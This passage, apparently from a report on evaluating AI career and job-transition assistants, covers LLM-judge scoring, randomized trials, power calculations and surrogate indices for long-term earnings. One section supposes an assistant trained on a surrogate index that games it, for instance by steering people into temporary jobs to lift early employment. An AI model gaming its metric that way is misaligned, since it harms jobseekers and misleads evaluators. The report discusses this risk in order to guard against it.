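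One evaluation started with 39 criteria from a nonprofit's job coaches, which its designers cut to ten that a reader could judge from a transcript. They dropped compassion for nervous callers, for example, because a transcript doesn't record the nerves that a coach in the room can see. Twelve job coaches then marked 54 transcripts as pass or fail on each criterion. On several criteria, the coaches agreed with one another less often than chance would predict.

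The coaches were careful, but some passed only excellent feedback while others failed only the worst. Agreement was twice as high among the strict coaches. Welch and Ghoshal therefore rewrote the criteria until people could apply them consistently. They first replaced "honest but kind," which nobody could score, with separate criteria for accuracy and kindness, then dropped kindness because the AI was rarely unkind. They set a low bar for accuracy, failing only feedback that wildly overpraised a weak answer. They had too few examples of excellent feedback to train a judge to recognize it.

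For nine of the criteria, they prompted a language model to mark transcripts as the coaches had, refined the prompts on one set of transcripts and checked them on another. These AI judges then scored all 825 calls from the pilot. They found that ACE overpraised weak answers, rarely had a real dialogue with callers, and seldom got them to try an answer again. Welch and Ghoshal redesigned it and randomly split 150 live calls between the old and new versions:

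| Behavior on the call | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Caller tried an answer again after feedback | 46% | 96% |
| ACE kept its feedback short enough to absorb | 44% | 98% |
| ACE helped the caller build an answer from their own experience | 10% | 68% |
| ACE asked callers to reflect on their answers first | 0% | 60% |

These differences are too large to be chance. But the redesign targeted the same behaviors that the judges scored, so the results show that the new version behaves as its designers wanted, but not whether callers interview better. More practice probably helps, as it seemed to in the Michigan workshops, but pushing people to repeat an answer could annoy them enough that they hang up. Welch and Ghoshal suggest adding a judge for annoyingness and leave the effect on interview readiness to later work.

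### What these scores can show about jobs

Scores are most useful for catching errors that are bad for almost anyone, such as an invented qualification on a resume or praise for an answer that would alarm an employer. A developer can fix these without running a trial first. Scores can also show that a new version has brought back an old fault. For ACE, this costs 10 to 20 cents per call.

These evaluations can't show whether users follow the advice, whether suitable vacancies exist nearby, or whether the user would have found the same job alone. A judge that agrees perfectly with job coaches also repeats their mistakes about what gets people hired. Bob Emploi's broad mix of tips would probably get a higher completeness score than the French motivational message, which was only a few sentences long. But only the message was followed by a clear gain in employment.

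Even when better practice helps, the effect on employment may be small. Suppose 40 percent of callers get an interview within three months, and the new coach raises their chance of an offer from 25 to 30 percent. The share of all callers who find work would rise from 10 to 12 percent. A trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase. A test with 150 calls can be used to choose between two versions of a conversation, but it can't measure an effect this small.

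### Randomized trials

At least one randomized trial of AI career conversations has reported results. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes the trial, which Soh and colleagues ran first with college students and then with a larger sample recruited online. Participants spent four days on activities such as choosing a career goal that suited their interests and skills, either with an assistant built on GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. People who talked with the AI ended up less committed to their career plans than those who kept a journal.

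Doubting a career plan may help someone whose plan is unrealistic, but someone with a sensible plan may lose weeks reconsidering it. The trial used questionnaires about career identity and followed up after one month, so it can't show which happened. It does show that talking to an assistant can change people's plans, an effect that a developer who measured only satisfaction would miss.

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (2026) is the registration of a trial that will measure work and pay among about 4,000 young jobseekers on the Kenyan coast. They are randomly divided into four equal groups. One group gets no extra guidance, one sees a human mentor, one uses an AI assistant called Compass, and one gets both. The mentors come from the jobseekers' communities and offer up to six half-hour sessions.

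Compass, made by Tabiya, asks people what they want from a job and what skills they have, including skills from informal work. It then ranks options by multiplying how well each fits the person's preferences by their estimated chance of success. This resembles the French formula for ranking vacancies, which also gives little weight to attractive jobs that the person is unlikely to get.

For half of the people offered Compass, the help ends with the recommendation. The others have a further conversation in which Compass helps them plan when and how to act on it and encourages them to commit to the plan. Both halves get the same recommendation and facts, so any difference in their outcomes comes from the extra conversation. A human counselor would struggle to separate information from encouragement this way. Mentors see Compass's profile of each person and its recommendations, but they don't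 know who had the extra conversation.

For this conversation, the researcher instructed Compass to be truthful, avoid guarantees and explain trade-offs. The researcher also told it not to push people toward jobs that are easy to fill, which is how some of Detroit's contractors had raised their placement counts.

The trial has three primary outcomes:

- Work and pay: whether people did paid work in the last seven days, combined with their monthly earnings.
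- Match quality: how well their main occupation fits the preferences they stated before the trial.
- Following the advice: whether they applied for jobs, searched or chose training in the recommended field.

Because the evaluation uses people's earlier preferences, Compass can't score well by persuading them to want whatever job they end up with. The measure of whether people follow advice would rise even if the advice were bad, so it means little unless work or match quality also improves. The researcher also plans to use a surrogate index, based on a long-running Kenyan survey, to predict earnings and job quality four years ahead.

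An earlier version of the registration had many more primary outcomes, some measured after only four weeks. The researcher cut the list in August 2026 and moved all the primary outcomes to six to nine months, before any of those results existed. This makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterward.

The trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between everyone offered guidance and the control group. For an employment rate near 50 percent, that is about 5 percentage points, more than twice the gain in Rhode Island or from the French motivational message. Compass could therefore have an effect as large as those gains even if the Kenya trial shows no clear effect. The test of whether AI and mentors work better together has even less statistical power, and the researcher treats it as exploratory. Guidance ended on September 18, 2026, so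 results should come in 2027. They will apply most directly to young people trying to enter work, and less to people who have lost an established career.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) found employment gains from a different kind of AI tool in 2,000 refugee cases. In the control group, 44.7 percent had at least six months of work in a row. Assignment to AI matching raised this share by 4.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.8 to 8.9). The longest run of work rose by only about half a month on average, which could be chance. Because the trial was double-blind, its results didn't depend on refugees choosing to use a tool or trusting its advice, as a chatbot's would.

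### Outcomes, comparison groups and follow-up

None of these generative AI assistants has yet shown an effect on employment or earnings. Only the Kenya trial is set up to compare users' work and pay with those of similar people who got no guidance.

| Assistant | Outcome measured | Comparison group | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillUp AI | Use and quality of answers | None reported | None reported |
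| PathPilot | Use and user ratings | None | One survey, about 42 replies |
| Coach | Use and certification | Learners offered Coach more flexibly | Until certification |
| AIR's tools at Per Scholas | Job readiness, job attainment and time to employment (planned) | Other combinations of tools and staff support | Final report due in 2028 |
| UK jobs homepage | Ease of use | Another design | During user testing |
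| ACE | AI judges' scores | Old version, assigned at random | The same call |
| GPT-4o career reflection | Commitment to career plans | Journaling, assigned at random | One month |
| Compass | Work and pay, match quality, following advice | No guidance or a human mentor, assigned at random | Six to nine months, results due in 2027 |

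## How to evaluate a job-transition assistant

The best model for testing an assistant on displaced workers is South Carolina's trial of automated job referrals, run by the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research. Virtual Recruiter, the service it tested, only matches vacancies to a saved profile, but chatbot developers could use nearly the same trial design.

### How the South Carolina trial works

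*South Carolina Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessments (RESEA) Randomized Controlled Trial*, by Pepin, Jenkins and colleagues, sets out a plan for testing Virtual Recruiter, a service that searches for vacancies. The state requires the unemployment claimants who seem most likely to use up their benefits to attend meetings. When a claimant first enters this program, a computer-generated random number determines whether staff will offer to sign them up for Virtual Recruiter. Staff make the offer at the first meeting, set the service to search every day, and help the claimant turn on email or text alerts. At later meetings, they ask whether the vacancies have been relevant and change the settings if not.

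Everyone else attends the same meetings and can sign up alone. Both groups therefore face the same threat of losing benefits, so the threat can't explain a difference between them, though it might in Rhode Island. The extra attention from staff could still explain part of any difference.

The researchers planned a two-month pilot around the city of Columbia before the main trial to check that random assignment worked, staff followed instructions and the data systems recorded what happened. They will exclude the pilot data from the results. Enrollment for the main trial then runs for a full year, so the results won't depend on one hiring season.

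### Choose the outcomes before launch

Evaluators who choose their outcomes after seeing the results can nearly always find one that improved. Pepin and colleagues listed 13 primary outcomes in January 2026, before the trial began, which prevents them from switching later. But if the service had no effect and the 13 outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 49 percent chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level. The real figure is lower because many of the outcomes are related, such as employment and earnings in the same quarter. An evaluator would do better to name one main outcome and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

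One outcome on the list worth copying is combined earnings and unemployment benefits six quarters after the claim began. Unlike a count of benefit weeks, this total gets worse when people drop their claims without finding work.

The four measures of match quality are weaker. They record whether a person's first new job is in the same occupation as the old one, with some measures defining occupation more narrowly than others, and they leave out people who found no work. Staying in the same occupation also isn't always good, and Ruth, the claims processor, might be better off leaving hers.

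This table gives a possible set of outcomes for the five objectives an assistant could have:

| Objective | Outcome | Source | In the South Carolina plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Has a job two quarters after the claim | Wage records | Yes |
| Match quality | Earns at least 90 percent of old quarterly pay after two years, with jobless people counted as a no | Wage records | No, only occupation |
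| Earnings | Total pay and benefits over two years, with zeros included | Wage and benefit records | Yes, over six quarters |
| Wellbeing | Score on a depression and anxiety questionnaire after six months and two years | Survey | No |
| Worker's own goals | Progress after a year toward goals written down before any advice | Survey | No |

Pepin and colleagues also plan to use a statistical model to predict the service's effects on different kinds of claimants, then check whether those who leave benefits sooner also earn less later. This would directly test whether leaving sooner leads people to take worse jobs.

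### Decide who gets access

A developer who controls access can give the assistant to a random half of the people who ask for it. If anyone can use it, as with Bob Emploi, the developer can only encourage a random half of jobseekers to use it, by email or through a caseworker. If the assistant will reach most jobseekers in an area, the evaluation also needs comparison areas without it, because users may take jobs that others would have gotten.

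In either design, jobseekers in the comparison group may ask a general chatbot the same questions they would have asked the new assistant. The release of GPT-4 caused a similar problem for the cover letter study by Cui and colleagues. The trial then measures what the assistant adds to the tools people already use. An agency deciding whether to buy the assistant needs to know this, but a small effect wouldn't mean that AI advice in general is useless. Evaluators should ask both groups which tools they use.

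The assistant may also change during the trial. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on a workshop of experts from online platforms and universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out that many long experiments test a product that its developers keep updating, so the result is the effect of a sequence of versions. A developer could freeze the assistant, but it would be out of date after two years. It is more practical to fix the assistant's objective and the kind of advice it gives, record which version each person used, and describe the result as the effect of access to a changing service.

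### How many people the trial needs

To compare employment rates in two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who would find work without help, and $d$ is the smallest gain worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect when the assistant has none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (80 percent power) of detecting a gain of size $d$ if it exists.

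Suppose 60 percent of people would be working again without the assistant, and the developer wants to detect a rise of 1.5 percentage points, about the gain in Rhode Island. Then $n$ is $2 \times 7.84 \times 0.24 / 0.000225$, or about 16,700 people per group. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many.

That calculation assumes that everyone offered the assistant uses it and nobody else does. If encouragement raises use by only 20 percentage points, and using the assistant raises a person's chance of a job by 1.5 points, the average gain across the encouraged group is 0.3 points. The effect is a fifth as large, so the trial needs 25 times as many people:

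| Difference in use between the groups | Average gain in employment | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1.5 points | 16,700 |
| 80 points | 1.2 points | 26,100 |
| 50 points | 0.75 points | 66,900 |
| 20 points | 0.3 points | 418,000 |

South Carolina refers about 17,200 claimants a year to its program, so it would need almost 50 years to enroll enough people for the last row. Raising take-up is usually cheaper than finding more people, which is a good reason to have staff complete registration during a meeting. Evaluators can also raise take-up by asking people whether they want the assistant and randomizing only those who say yes. The result then applies only to people who wanted it, but they are the ones who would use it after launch.

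Pepin and colleagues expect their 17,000-person trial in South Carolina to detect changes as small as 2 percentage points in employment (from a base of 67.6 percent), $418 in quarterly earnings, or 0.31 weeks in time on benefits. Programs of this kind typically cut time on benefits by about half a week, so the trial should detect a typical effect on benefits. It could easily miss gains in employment and wages as small as Rhode Island's, which were 1.5 points and about $290 a quarter. So if the trial finds shorter claims and no significant change in employment, that will not show that people left benefits without finding jobs.

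### Link users to wage records

South Carolina's employment department already holds the benefit and wage records for both groups, so the researchers don't have to rely on surveys. A private developer would need participants' permission and an agreement with the state to get the same records. It should ask for permission before the random assignment, because if it asks only people who went on to use the assistant, it will have no comparable records for the others.

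Federal tax records would include much of the out-of-state work and self-employment that state wage records miss. Social Finance describes a project that links training program data to anonymized Census and Internal Revenue Service records, then compares participants with similar people who didn't take part. Social Finance calls the estimates as reliable as those from randomized trials. The federal evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance gives reason to doubt that claim, because its matching probably missed differences in people's prospects. The records would be more useful for following people whom a developer had already assigned at random.

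### Survey wellbeing in a smaller group

The South Carolina study will not measure wellbeing because all of its outcomes come from administrative records. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* describes a career reflection trial whose main finding, a weaker commitment to career plans, would not have appeared in such records either.

Wellbeing surveys can cover a sample of users, since detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 replies per group. But the average effect can be too small to detect when only some people benefit. In the Michigan JOBS trial, the workshop reduced depressive symptoms by about 0.2 standard deviations, but only among the high-risk quarter of jobseekers. The average effect across all jobseekers would have been about 0.05, which takes roughly 6,300 replies per group to detect. Surveying only high-risk people would take about 400 replies per group.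 It makes sense to survey a larger share of high-risk people, plus some low-risk people in case the assistant makes them feel worse.

Both groups should get the survey in the same way, for example by text message from the employment agency, and not through the assistant.

### Follow people for at least two years

Some effects take years to appear, so a 12-month evaluation can miss them. In Switzerland, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* tested software that recommends which canton (region) a refugee should live in, based on where they are likely to find work. During the first year, employment was almost the same whether or not refugees had been assigned an AI recommendation. After three years, at least one adult had a job in 47.7 percent of cases without AI matching, and the share was 5.2 percentage points higher with it (95 percent interval,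 1.1 to 9.2 points).

The algorithm's effect also varied with the date of enrollment, although the researchers kept the algorithm unchanged throughout. It had no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021, but it raised the share of months in work by 3.9 percentage points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The pandemic probably explains the difference, because the algorithm had learned from earlier data, though the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

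Displaced workers usually return to work faster than refugees find their first job, so an assistant's effects on them may appear sooner. Two years is a reasonable minimum follow-up for an assistant that mainly suggests vacancies. An assistant that recommends courses needs a longer follow-up because people search less for jobs while they train (the lock-in effect).

### Estimating later effects early

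Few developers will wait five years to decide whether to keep a feature. Pepin and colleagues plan to estimate long-term effects with a surrogate index, a prediction of a long-term outcome based on several short-term ones. Athey and colleagues describe the method in *The Surrogate Index*. It has three steps:

1. Take records of earlier jobseekers that cover many years. Use them to predict the long-term outcome from short-term ones, such as employment and pay in each of the first six quarters, and from background characteristics.
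2. Apply this prediction to everyone in the new trial, using their own short-term outcomes.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people without the assistant from the average for people who were offered it.

In symbols:

$$\hat\tau = \overline{\hat\mu(S,X)}_{\text{offered}} - \overline{\hat\mu(S,X)}_{\text{not offered}}$$

$S$ stands for a person's short-term outcomes, $X$ for their background and $\hat\mu(S,X)$ for the long-term outcome predicted from both.

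Suppose past records suggest that each extra dollar earned in the first year is associated with $2.50 more in earnings over five years, and each extra quarter in work with a further $4,000. If the assistant raises first-year earnings by $400 and time in work by 0.05 quarters, its estimated effect on five-year earnings is $1,000 plus $200, or $1,200.

The method depends on two main assumptions in addition to random assignment. One, called surrogacy, is that the assistant affects later outcomes only through the short-term outcomes. People with the same background and the same outcomes in the first six quarters must do equally well later whether or not they had the assistant. This assumption would fail if the assistant taught people interview skills that helped them change jobs three years later.

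The other assumption, called comparability, is that early outcomes predict later ones the same way in the old records as in the trial. This would fail if the old records came from a period when office jobs lasted longer than they do now.

### The test in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, California's welfare-to-work program. They treated Riverside as a new trial and hid its long-term results. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the old records, and hid who had been in the program. They then used different numbers of early quarters of data to predict the program's effect on average employment in Riverside over nine years. The true effect was 6.4 percentage points.

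| Quarters of data | Average effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of records on employment, earnings and welfare, the index came close to the true effect. Assuming that the early gain would last would have overestimated the effect by more than 80 percent, because Riverside's advantage faded. Athey and colleagues report that the index also reduced standard errors by 35 percent, because it leaves out variation in later employment unrelated to the program.

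Only the nine-year result showed that six quarters of data were enough. With three quarters, the index predicted 4.2 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3.4 to 5.0, which excludes the nine-year estimate. A developer with only three quarters of data would have had a precise estimate that was too low, and no sign of the error.

The data also allowed a test of the assumptions. After six quarters, being in the program no longer helped to predict later employment, which is consistent with surrogacy. Comparability did not hold, because nine-year employment was about a percentage point lower in Riverside than among similar people in the other counties. This did little harm to the estimate, perhaps because an error that affects both groups equally cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. Without assuming surrogacy, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to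 +12.4 points. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumptions, and one success in California doesn't guarantee that they will hold elsewhere.

### Tests on other programs

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise with nine randomized trials in developing countries that had followed people for 5 to 20 years, including tests of cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy. The index underestimated the long-term effect by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, or about half of the average true effect of 0.105. Its standard errors were only 52 percent as large as those of the long-term results, so its estimates looked more certain despite being too low on average.

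Bernard and colleagues give two explanations. The short-term surveys missed some of the ways the programs helped people, and the prediction models pulled everyone's predicted outcome toward the average, which shrinks the difference between the groups. How well a model predicted individual outcomes had no clear relationship with how well it estimated effects. So a model that accurately forecasts users' pay may not accurately measure how much the assistant helps them.

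The bias appeared smaller for simple programs, such as a cash grant, than for programs with several parts, but with only 16 treatments this could be chance. A chatbot that gives each person different advice is closer to a program with several parts. None of the nine trials tested help with job search, so the size of the bias may be different for a job-transition assistant.

A test on Job Corps, the youth training program, is more relevant. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) used earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict weekly earnings in the fourth. The index estimated a gain of $7.05 a week, while the trial found $15.30. The "new" data and the "old records" came from a random split of the same trial, so the comparability assumption held and the surrogacy assumption failed.

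Hung and Chen trace the problem to how training affects early earnings. In ordinary records, people with low early earnings usually go on to earn little, but trainees have low early earnings because they are studying, and many catch up later. Hung and Chen's method uses extra information to adjust for differences in ability. Its estimate was $16.43, but with a much wider margin of error. A standard index would probably favor an assistant that recommends quick jobs over one that recommends courses, even if the courses were better.

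The index can also overestimate a program's long-term effect. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie imagines a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan. Some would work anyway, some would work only while the subsidy lasts, and some would never work. In old records, women with jobs at 23 usually still have them at 30, because most of them would work anyway. The subsidy raises employment at 23 only among women who will stop working when it ends, so the index predicts a lasting gain that won't happen. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes another cause. If people in the old records received further help after doing well early, the index attributes their later success to the early outcomes alone.

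McKenzie suggests using several quarters of data and more kinds of outcome, such as hours, attitudes toward work and mental health. This gives an evaluator another reason to survey wellbeing early.

### Why an index can work where targets failed

The index and the Job Training Partnership Act's targets both use early employment and pay, but in different ways. A center could meet its targets by admitting people with good prospects. In a randomized trial, these people are split about evenly between the two groups, so admitting more of them raises both averages without changing the difference between them, unless they also gain more from the help.

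Even with random assignment, a developer can find ways to raise early outcomes without improving later ones. Suppose an index gives most weight to having a job after six months. An assistant trained to raise the index might send people to temporary-help agencies, as some of Detroit's contractors did. Early employment would rise, and the index would predict lasting gains, because most people with early jobs in the old records had steadier jobs than these.

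Athey and colleagues make the same point about advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when ads are informative, but not when a misleading ad attracts people with no interest in the product. Using several measures, such as clicks and time spent on the website, reduces the problem. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform that finds that people active after seven days tend to be active after 60, then sends a notification every seven days. The notifications raise seven-day activity but remove the reason it predicted 60-day activity.

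The experts at their workshop agreed that an index works best for experiments like the ones used to build it. An index built from trials of job alerts could help a developer choose between two ways of sending alerts, but it would be a poor guide to whether the assistant should start recommending courses. Using the index to judge finished versions is also safer than training the assistant on it directly, because training would exploit the index's weaknesses much faster.

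According to the workshop, platforms rarely find that an effect reverses over time, and at Netflix the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of experiments. But reversals did occur when the change affected quality. Facebook found that sending only the most relevant notifications reduced the time people spent on the site at first but increased it after a year. These experiments measured how much people used a product, so they can't show how often early gains in employment reverse.

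### Test the index again and keep a group without the assistant

An index needs regular checks against actual long-term results, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating one requires at least some long experiments. After six quarters, the developer should record the index's prediction for the third year. When that year's wage records arrive, the developer can compare the prediction with the actual difference between the groups.

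The developer should also repeat the check that Athey and colleagues ran in Riverside. Among people with the same background and the same outcomes in the first six quarters, those offered the assistant should earn the same on average in the third year as those who weren't. If they don't, the index is missing part of the effect. These checks are weak in small samples. If the index predicted a gain of $1,200 and the measured difference was $300 with a margin of error of $1,500, the index could be right or badly wrong. Combining several years of users would narrow the margin. The developer should also rebuild the prediction from recent records every year or so, and whenever the assistant starts giving a new kind of advice.

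All of this requires a comparison group without the assistant, even after launch, but that group can be fairly small. When nearly everyone else gets the assistant, their average outcome is estimated so precisely that detecting a 1.5-point gain takes only about 8,400 people without it, half the comparison group an evenly split trial would need. A service with 300,000 new users a year could give a random 5 percent of them an ordinary job board instead and detect a gain of about 1.1 points, if all the others used the assistant.

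Withholding something that might help people can harm them, and the developer should tell users about the random assignment when it asks for permission to see their wage records. South Carolina reduces the harm by letting everyone in the comparison group sign up on their own. If many of them do, the service will look less effective, so the researchers will need to track how many sign up.
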